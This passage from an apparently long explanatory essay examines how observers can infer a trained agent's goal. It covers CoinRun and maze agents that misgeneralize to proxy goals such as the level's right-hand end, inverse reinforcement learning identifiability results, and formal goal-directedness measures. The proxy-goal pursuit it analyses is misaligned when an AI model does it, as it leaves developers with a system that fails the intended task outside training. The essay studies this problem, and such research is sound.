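It is also unclear how far a setting extends. The training levels differed from one another, and if each is its own setting, "seeks the coin" doesn't support a forecast about even the next ordinary level. If a setting instead includes all the levels in which the agent acts as a coin-seeker would, the attribution can never fail, because every apparent failure belongs to a different setting. A useful boundary has to be drawn in advance, for example around all levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Drawing it there assumes that the coin's position might affect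 whether the attribution holds and that, say, the layout of the obstacles won't. The relative view was supposed to avoid such assumptions about what the agent would do in untried levels.

The relative view can also assign two goals to behaviour that a single goal explains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether policies that scored badly on the intended goal in distinguishing levels had lost their competence. In their maze with cheese in the corner, all the policies did well in levels where the proxy and intended goals agree. In the distinguishing levels, their scores on the proxy goal suggested that they were still competent enough to pursue it, although the researchers had never used that goal in training. On the relative view, such a policy seeks the cheese in one kind of maze and the corner in another. The goal of going to the corner covers both, and an observer who had considered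 it during training could have predicted where the policy would go once the cheese moved.

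## How far more behaviour can narrow down the goal

An observer who is unsure which goal a policy has can watch it for longer, but how much they learn depends on the settings they watch it in. Inverse reinforcement learning gives a precise way to study this. It starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. The observer can then attribute that reward function to the policy as its goal, and predict that the policy will do whatever maximises it in a new setting.

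Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse. They build on a condition that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. Let *R* list the reward for arriving at each state. Let *P*ₐ contain the probabilities that action *a* leads from each state to each other state, and let *P*_π contain the same probabilities for the action that the policy π chooses. Then π is optimal for *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

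$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, *I* is the identity matrix, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the expected total reward from each state onwards under the policy. The condition requires that switching to another action for one step never increases this total. It rules out some reward functions, but many usually remain. These always include the reward function that is zero everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal if nothing earns a reward.

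### A thousand ordinary levels and one unusual one

Suppose that an observer of the CoinRun agent considers only two goals, the coin and the right-hand end, and thinks them equally likely. Whichever goal the agent has, it follows that goal in 95 per cent of levels and slips in the rest. After 1,000 ordinary levels, with 950 successes and 50 slips, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid D)}{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.95}\right)^{950}\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.05}\right)^{50}=1$$

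Both goals require the same run in each of these levels, so each success or failure is equally likely under either goal. The observer has learned a lot about the agent's reliability, but nothing about which of the two goals it has.

In the next level, the coin is on a side platform away from the route to the end, and the agent runs past it. An agent pursuing the right-hand end would do this 95 per cent of the time, while one pursuing the coin would do it only by mistake, 5 per cent of the time. The odds are now 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, in favour of the right-hand end. A second level like this would make them 361 to 1.

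These odds assume that a coin-seeker slips as rarely in the unusual level as in ordinary ones. The ordinary levels can't support this assumption, because the coin was at the end in all of them. Perhaps the agent wants coins but can't recognise one anywhere else. Suppose the observer thinks there is an even chance that a coin-seeker would have this blind spot, in which case it would run to the end as reliably as an agent with the other goal. After the agent has ignored the coin in *n* unusual levels, the odds in favour of the right-hand end are

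$$\frac{0.95^n}{\tfrac12\,(0.95^n)+\tfrac12\,(0.05^n)}=\frac{2}{1+19^{-n}}$$

The odds that the agent is after the right-hand end rather than the coin are 1.9 to 1 after one level and never exceed 2 to 1. Repeating the test soon stops helping, because a coin-seeker that fails to recognise the moved coin behaves just like an agent that is after the right-hand end. The observer needs a different kind of level, perhaps one with a tall wall next to the moved coin, so that the coin looks more as it did in training.

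Even if the observer can dismiss the blind spot, the moved coin is evidence against one goal but doesn't single out another. The agent would have run past the coin whether its goal was to reach the end wall, to move right for as long as possible, to get as far as possible from its starting point, or to collect coins at the end of a level and otherwise go right. If the observer had split the initial 50 per cent for "right-hand end" equally among these four goals, each would now have just under 24 per cent.

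The test with the permeable wall distinguished between the first two of these goals. Starting the agent at the right-hand end would distinguish moving right from getting away from the start. No test could rule out every version of the last goal, the switching goal modelled on Goodman's "grue".

### What an observer can learn by choosing the environments

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function. The first, representational unidentifiability, arises when no environment could distinguish the candidate reward functions. For example, doubling every reward, or adding 5 to the reward for every state, never changes which behaviour is best, so these changes matter little for forecasts. Amin and Singh also include constant rewards, which fit any behaviour and therefore predict nothing. An observer has to rule these out by assumption.

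Experimental unidentifiability arises when candidate goals predict the same behaviour in the environments tried so far but would differ in another. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or there may also be a smaller reward at *y*, a square on one of the shortest paths. Rearranging the walls can show that *y* is rewarding too. Another maze can show how the two rewards compare, for example if the agent prefers *y* when *y* is four steps away and *x* is eleven.

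Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states can eliminate experimental unidentifiability. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. The choice shows which state of the pair has the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst.
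2. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes.

One experiment can run these choices for many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. With 100 states and an allowed error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough. The observer could then predict the agent's behaviour, except where choices are close, in any environment made from the same states, including untried ones.

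Real experimenters have fewer options. Someone who can only build maze walls, for example, can't make a step in one corner take the agent to the opposite corner. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They tested this on simulated ten-by-ten mazes where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points, even in the best of the many versions they tried. They report that choosing further mazes this way was effective.

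The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward function in every environment, which a trained policy may not do. The CoinRun agent's network was fixed after training, so it could work out a new plan only if training had already given it that ability. If a policy doesn't behave optimally for any single goal across the observer's tests, the tests will eventually rule out every reward function except the constant ones. The observer then knows that no single goal, perfectly pursued, explains the policy's behaviour, but has no prediction of what the policy will do in the next setting.

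### What different kinds of data leave tied

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions cannot be told apart even with unlimited data of a given kind. Two of the ambiguities they describe are especially important for prediction.

The first is potential shaping, which assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. This is like giving the agent points when it enters a room and taking them back when it leaves, so the agent gains nothing by changing its route. Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics.

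The second is redistribution, which changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same. If a jump is equally likely to land on ledge A or ledge B, a reward of 1 for either ledge has the same average as a reward of 3 for A and −1 for B. Redistribution can also assign any reward to impossible results, since they don't affect the average.

| What the observer has | Reward functions that stay tied |
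|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | All those that make the same actions optimal |
| The action probabilities of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Those related by potential shaping or redistribution |
| Complete runs by that agent | The same, and any that differ only in parts of the environment it can't reach |
| Noisy human comparisons of short pieces of behaviour | Those that differ only on impossible moves |
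| Error-free comparisons of the same pieces | At least those that differ by a positive scale factor or on impossible moves |

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than one that always chooses the best action. The perfect agent's choices show only which action is best. If an observer knows how the chance of a mistake depends on how much worse the action is, the noisy agent's mistakes also show how much better the best action is. Likewise, a person who prefers one run to another 99 times out of 100 reveals more about how much better they consider it than someone who always prefers it.

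Skalse and colleagues call a tie between reward functions harmless if every tied function leads to the same answer to the observer's question. Most of the data sources they study are enough to work out an optimal policy in the environment the data came from.

### When the dynamics change

The two rewards give the jump the same average score as long as both ledges are equally likely. If every jump in a new level lands on B, one reward gives the agent 1 point for jumping and the other takes 1 away. An agent that could stand still for 0 points would jump under the first reward and stand still under the second.

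Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Let τ₁ be the old dynamics and τ₂ the new ones, and choose any target value 𝓛(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. For any reward function *R*₁ there is another, *R*₂, that is tied with it under τ₁ but satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau_2(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right]=\mathcal{L}(s,a)\quad\text{wherever }\tau_1(s,a)\neq\tau_2(s,a)$$

Because one can choose the targets freely, the tied reward functions can favour almost any behaviour where the dynamics have changed. According to the paper, if the new environment's states are also very different from the old one's, the inferred reward there depends mostly on the inductive bias of the inference method. A CoinRun level with a moved coin is arguably an example, since the agent never saw one in training.

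This result relies on rewards that can depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is no longer possible, but different rewards can still explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour under fixed dynamics then identifies the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general spaces of states and actions, and adds that the reward can differ wherever the observed policy never goes. For these rewards, the shaping term contains an average over the next states that the old dynamics produce. Under new dynamics this term may no longer cancel out, so rewards that explained the same behaviour can have different optimal actions.

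Researchers can use further assumptions to choose among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula that produces a different fitting reward for each assignment of long-term values to the states, then narrows these down with assumptions such as sparsity, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Someone who assumed sparsity for a trained policy would need a reason to think training produces sparse goals. The assumption wouldn't have helped much in CoinRun, since a reward for the coin and a reward for the end of the level are both sparse.

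Observing the agent under several sets of dynamics narrows down the goal further. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that watching one agent in two groups with sufficiently different dynamics can rule out rewards that explain its behaviour in only one of them. A separate constant for each state remains undetermined. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that an inferred reward can transfer to new settings even if it isn't fully identified, provided that the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. Roughly, this means that no environment's dynamics are a combination of the others'.

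The number of environments matters less than what the agent can do in them. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. Whether it does depends on which differences in outcome the available routes can produce. In CoinRun, suppose the reward is *w*₁ for touching the coin plus *w*₂ for reaching the end. The coin is at the end of every training level, so any route that reaches one reaches the other, and behaviour there depends only on the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂. Weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 all fit that behaviour. The agent can reach one without the other only in a level where the coin is elsewhere.

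Observers can also try to learn less than the exact reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the agent's true reward, which is closer to what a forecaster needs. Even this can fail when all the data come from one fixed pair of policies, so the observer still has to vary what the agent faces.

All these results assume that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption for new environments, and assume only that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old one. They calculate the smallest advantage each option could have over its alternative in the agent's view, on a scale where −1 means that the data rule nothing out. An observer can exclude an option only if its alternative's smallest possible advantage is above zero. For their medical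 AI in the new setting, the values for the two treatments are −0.4 and −0.8, so the observer can't exclude either.

These figures assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. If the AI instead pursues a proxy that counts a patient as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time when the intended measure does, the bounds widen to −0.64 and −0.82. With no assumption about the proxy, both fall to −1. Observing the AI in more environments whose workings it has learned tightens the bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed and could believe anything about how it changed, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any decision.

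### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

In the example of the coin-seeker with a blind spot, the inferred goal depended on which mistakes the observer thought the agent made. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who assumes nothing about these mistakes. The paper describes an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and limitations. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

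Any reward function can be part of a fitting pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring what humans want, but their three "degenerate" pairs are easy to apply to the CoinRun agent:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour for any reward function.
- The agent gets a reward for each action that it in fact takes, and its planner always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
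- The agent gets a penalty for each action that it in fact takes, and its planner always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every pair of a goal and a way of acting on it also has an opposite that produces the same behaviour. If an agent that seeks coins competently fits the behaviour, so does one that hates coins and is systematically bad at avoiding them. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in all of them.

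A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Anyone with a fitting pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If (*p*₀, *R*₀) is one of these, then for every fitting pair (*p*, *R*)

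$$K(p_0,R_0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

where *c* is small in any reasonable programming language. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The negated partner of a sensible pair is also about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs.

This doesn't show that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The shortest program for the policy might itself use a sensible planner and reward, in which case all the pairs would be about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that this isn't so for humans. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to specify every bias in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what the person will pay for chocolate or wine. They also point out that people have long looked for a simple way to separate human goals from human errors and haven't found one. But the shortest description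 of what someone does might also include a detailed account of their biases, and the failure so far to find a simple method is weak evidence.

One could also object that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one can construct degenerate pairs there too, such as a law that lists everything that happens. A defender can answer that physicists mostly want to predict events, including the results of experiments nobody has run, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and so can predict everything they will do. The remaining problem is to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, which matters to anyone building a machine to help them.

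Some of these ties don't matter to someone who only wants forecasts. The coin-seeker and the incompetent coin-hater behave identically everywhere, so naming either one gives the same predictions. Ties do matter when the tied pairs match in the fitting range but differ elsewhere, as with Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs. The program that searches has the goal of winning and a competent planner. The program that uses a table resembles the second degenerate pair, since it is in effect rewarded for making the moves in the table. A short search procedure might well be the simplest explanation of both programs' games. An observer who chose it for that reason would correctly predict that the searching program adapts when the rules are reversed, but would wrongly predict the same of the program that uses a table.

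Another reply is to add assumptions about the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) assumes that a person uses the same planner for several tasks, so that an observer can learn about the person's biases from what the tasks have in common. It also assumes that the person is close to rational, which excludes the negated pair. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer needs such assumptions. They think people must already share some, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

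The assumption of a shared planner is harder to defend for a trained policy. An agent might plan well around familiar obstacles but fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Its planner would then work differently in the new levels, and an observer who assumed otherwise would wrongly attribute the recognition failure to the agent's goal.

### Varied tests and varied training

An observer can learn more about a finished policy's goal by moving the coin in tests, but moving it during training produces a different policy. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue it, so evidence that the original agent moved to the right would have been a poor basis for predicting what these agents would do.

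In practice, developers often test an agent and then train it further. Suppose that tests show an agent running past moved coins, and the developer adds levels with moved coins to its training. The odds of 19 to 1 that the agent's goal was the right-hand end applied to the old network, so the observer has to start again with the new one. The levels that exposed the old goal are now part of the training distribution. If the new agent does well on them, training has fixed the known failure, but the observer needs other kinds of levels to look for a new proxy.

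Some systems infer a reward from human feedback and then act on it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* recommends varied training environments for these systems because they can improve both the inference and the resulting behaviour. An outside observer still has to find out which reward the system has inferred.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to identify a reward, and aims to generalise to new tasks. Amin and Singh's psychologist can let a mouse get used to each new maze before recording its choices, because its liking for food doesn't come from the psychologist. But a reinforcement learner needs a reward to learn from when it practises in a new maze, and the experimenter has to supply it. If the learner practises until it behaves optimally, its behaviour will reflect that reward and may no longer show which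 goal it had when it arrived. To identify that original goal, the observer has to keep the network fixed and accept that it may not behave optimally for any goal.

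## Formal measures of goal-directedness and the settings they cover

Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal a policy has, on the assumption that it has one. Other researchers, mostly starting from Dennett's intentional stance, have tried to measure how well a system's behaviour can be described by any goal at all. A high score on such a measure may be a reason to expect the policy to keep pursuing its goal in new settings, depending on which settings were used to compute the score.

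### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. An observer can treat the system as a device, which is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, whose actions the observer works out from what it is trying to achieve. Describing the neural network that the Go program AlphaGo used to choose moves as a device would take a long list of weights, while "its goal is to win at Go" is short. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

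The observer records a run, which consists of the system's inputs *x* and outputs *y*. Each device *d* in some chosen set gives those outputs a probability. So does each goal *u*, on the assumption that the system takes a best action for *u* except when it makes a mistake, with the rate of mistakes left open. The observer averages over each set, using prior weights *w*:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

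If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could react only to its last move and what was in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture gave that run about 940 times the probability that the device mixture did. When the triangle turned at each wall, the device mixture predicted it far better. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

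Another triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned towards the green one. It counted as an agent only when the researchers allowed goals to change during a run. Allowing this is reasonable, since people change their minds, but it means that a system can score as an agent even when its current goal is a poor guide to where it will go later.

Each of these scores comes from one run in one grid. The balloons never moved, so "reach the magenta balloon" and "reach the square where the magenta balloon is" would have fitted the run equally well. The score also depends on which goals and devices the observer considers and how much prior weight each gets, so Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective. They tested the method only in small gridworlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out.

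### A moved goal in the gridworld

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. On their definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the test environment and the agent mixture predicts its runs there better, on average, than the device mixture. Because the definition requires runs from the test environment, it can classify a failure only after it has happened.

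The test of the definition used a 20-by-20 grid with a marked goal square. The runs came from hand-written rules that imitate different kinds of policy, not from trained networks. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means a better prediction.

| What the policy does from a random starting point | −log *p*, agents | −log *p*, devices | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
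| Takes the shortest path to the marked goal, which is in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual square, although the marked goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it happens to meet a path it has memorised (loss of competence) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Takes the shortest path to the marked goal, wherever it is (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

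The calculation identifies the policy that has lost its competence, but it gives the misgeneralizing policy and the robust one the same probability. To distinguish those two, an observer has to look at the reward or infer which goal fits best.

The inferred goal depends on which candidate goals the observer considers. In the main text of the paper, every candidate is a fixed square, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 elsewhere. No reward function of this kind can express "go to the marked goal, wherever it is". The robust policy can still score as an agent in any single run, because the goal of reaching whichever square is marked explains that run. But if a different square is marked in the next run, no fixed square explains both runs. An observer with only these candidates would have to conclude that the policy had changed its goal, and could not predict where it would go in a third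 run.

An appendix to the paper adds the marked goal to the list, with the same prior weight as each square. This fixes the problem with the robust policy but brings back the tie from CoinRun while the marked goal stays in its usual square. With only fixed squares on the list, the observer would have become almost certain from runs in that period that the policy was after the usual square, but only because the list left out the rival goal. The observer would then have forecast that the policy would go to that square even after the marked goal moved, which is right for the misgeneralizing policy and wrong for the robust one.

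To break the tie, the observer needs some information about what training tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues mention a version of the agent mixture that could include this information by predicting, for each reward function, what a reinforcement learning algorithm would do after training on it. The calculation would then include the algorithm's inductive bias. They say that this version is intractable in practice, and that even the simpler one becomes intractable in large, complex environments, where it is also hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

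### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores a policy on how well a given utility function predicts its decisions.

Because a system can pursue a goal badly, they don't assume that it always makes the best choice. For every level of average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one keeps them from assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. These policies form the set Π_U. The score comes from the member of that set that best predicts the observed policy π, compared with guessing at random:

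$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese on its left or right, each equally likely. It sees the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model in the set also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

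A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements can be predicted perfectly from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a policy a negative score instead.

They also say that the score measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour "on distribution", and that it can change when the distribution does. A variation on their example makes this concrete. Suppose that the mouse always goes right, and let *q* be the share of trials with the cheese on the right. Its score for the cheese is then

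$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{cheese}}=\ln 2+q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

If the cheese is always on the right, as it might be in training, the score is 0.69, the highest possible, even though the goal has no influence on where the mouse goes. The score is 0.64 if the cheese is on the left in one trial out of a hundred, and 0 if it is equally likely to be on either side, although the mouse has not changed. The mouse's score for the goal of being on the right is 0.69 at every value of *q*, so the two goals have the same score in training.

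The score also depends on where a policy spends its time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them into different parts of the environment.

A similar effect appeared in one of their experiments, where an agent in a small grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region, policies that were optimal for the reward scored lower and lower for that reward, because reaching a large region is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. The scores stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy. The optimal policy went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it very well. An observer who attributed that narrower goal would expect the agent to go to the same squares from any starting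 point, but a policy that was optimal from every starting point would sometimes go to a closer part of the region.

### Systems that would adapt

A measure that uses only actual behaviour can mistake a coincidence for a goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They object that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the method uses only actual behaviour. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

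Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, moves the way it chose 75 per cent of the time, and slips the opposite way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change will switch to left.

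The mouse must know about the change because Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent relies on mechanism interventions, in which the experimenter makes the same change in every trial, lets the system learn, and observes its behaviour once learning has settled. In an object-level intervention, such as moving the coin in front of a trained CoinRun agent, the experimenter makes the change after learning is over, so the system has no chance to adapt.

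They also propose a test for what a system values for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

### Does a policy with frozen weights qualify?

Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as an agent, but not the trained policy, because most policies trained by reinforcement learning would change only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They treat a thermostat the same way. It wouldn't adapt if someone made the heater cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen.

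This fits the CoinRun results rather well. When the coin was placed randomly in some of the training levels, training produced policies that went for the coin. The network together with its training therefore responded to where the coin was, and in that sense was a coin-seeker all along, though the original finished network was not. Describing this larger system as seeking the coin gives a good forecast of what retraining will produce, but no forecast of what the existing network will do when the coin moves. The definition does have implications for untried situations, but they concern a larger system than the one an observer usually wants to predict.

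The same gap appears in their actor-critic model, where the actor's goal is whatever the critic rates highly. The model describes an actor and a critic that can adapt to each other. In CoinRun, learning had ended, and the actor's behaviour diverged from the critic's ratings at the permeable wall.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies decisions and goals correctly, but the proof assumes that an agent makes the best choice in every context where it has to decide. Training could not guarantee this for CoinRun, because the network never encountered a coin in the middle of a level. In the contexts that came up in training, heading right and heading for the coin are equally good choices. The proof also assumes that the agent breaks ties by a fixed order of preference, but it doesn't specify the order. A forecaster would need to know that order, which means knowing the inductive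 bias of the training method.

The words "in general" allow for exceptions. A network with memory might detect during an episode that someone had swapped the left and right controls, and start pressing the opposite buttons. Its behaviour would have adapted to a change in what its actions do, while its weights stayed the same. One could describe this as a new policy, or as a single fixed policy that responds to earlier events in the episode. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency always depends on such choices of description.

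Even if a network passed the test with swapped controls, an observer could not tell which goal it had. If the coin was at the end of the level as usual, the network would have recovered its ability to reach both the coin and the right-hand end, so the observer would still have to move the coin to tell which of the two was its goal.

### When every response is already known

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist with far more information than any real observer has. The theorist knows, or at least has a model of, how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. For the CoinRun agent, this would include how it behaves wherever the coin is placed. The theorist therefore has no behaviour left to predict and only asks which goals and beliefs are consistent with all of it.

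In their framework, an attribution is an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to see. The environment represents the system's beliefs about the world and need not resemble the real one. The system's goal is to make success happen at least once. The theorist may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour would be optimal in the imagined environment. For example, running past a moved coin could be optimal if success means reaching the end of the level, or if success means touching a real coin and any coin that isn't at the end is fake.

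The requirement is very easy to meet. Every system has at least one such interpretation. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, any behaviour is optimal. One could ask for more, namely an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet this stricter requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history. The proof has two parts:

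1. Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. If the mixture is optimal, each of those is optimal too, so the mixture can't be the only optimal behaviour.
2. For any deterministic behaviour, one can imagine an environment where the system permanently loses all hope of success as soon as it does anything else.

The rock in the pipe therefore qualifies, since it could be said to believe that it must stay exactly where it is, and so does Dennett's lectern. Whether the CoinRun agent qualifies depends on how the program running it selects actions, which has very little to do with whether the agent has a goal. The agent qualifies if the program always takes the most probable action, but not if the program picks actions at random using the network's probabilities.

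McGregor and colleagues present the result as a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, wants to tell from behaviour whether something is an agent. The other measures avoid the difficulty by limiting which goals count. The balloon experiments allowed only four goals. MacDermott and colleagues let an observer leave the system's own actions out of the utility function, so that the function can't just reward the system for doing whatever it does. These limits are sensible, but the observer chooses them, and any forecast based on the resulting goal depends partly on that choice. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which of the permitted attributions is better.

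They do show that an attribution can carry forward in time. If a system's behaviour is optimal for an imagined environment now, then after any sequence of inputs and actions it will be optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the first step and entering room X, and otherwise enters room Y without having succeeded. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Although the system is probably in X, it should choose B, because one success is enough and in X it has already succeeded. An observer who knew that the system was probably in X, but forgot that a second success added nothing, would wrongly predict A.

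This result can fail for systems with limited memory. It also shows only that some suitable attribution will exist at the next step, and there will usually be many others.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets a more demanding condition that also covers the system's internal state. That state must change in a way that is consistent with a rational agent updating its beliefs and acting on them. To apply this test, an observer must know the system's dynamics, not just its recorded behaviour.

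### Which measures cover interventions

| Measure | What the observer has to supply | What it implies for a fixed policy in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices (Orseau and colleagues) | An observed run, with lists of goals and devices | Nothing from the probability itself. The best-fitting goal gives a forecast, which depends on the list and the prior |
| Goal misgeneralization (Langosco and colleagues) | Runs from the new setting | A verdict on that setting, after the fact |
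| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | The policy's behaviour over one distribution of situations | Nothing, since the score can change with the distribution |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Behaviour after the system has adapted to each of many changes | Usually nothing, since the claim concerns what retraining would produce |
| Permitted attributions (McGregor and colleagues) | Responses to every possible input | Everything, but the observer already knew it |

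The first three measures summarise observed behaviour. Only the last two cover interventions, and neither gives a new forecast about a trained network.

To test whether a goal predicts a network's behaviour outside the training distribution, one would have to keep the network fixed, change its situation in many ways, and see whether the same goal predicts its behaviour throughout. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to predict well on one distribution, but leave this to future work. The method would work for the mouse that always goes right. Moving the cheese to the left in half the trials would cut the score for seeking the cheese from 0.69 to 0, while the score for seeking the right-hand side would not change. But one would have to run the mouse with the cheese on the left to learn this, and the scores would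 cover only the kinds of change tested.

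## Whether training history or inner workings predict behaviour in new settings

Shah's argument implies that an observer needs more than a record of successful predictions, and he suggests knowledge of how the system works or of its training method's inductive bias. Small agents are good for testing both suggestions because researchers can train hundreds of them and look inside their networks. If either suggestion is right, someone with that knowledge should be able to predict what an agent will do in a setting where nobody has watched it.

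### Choices between unfamiliar objects

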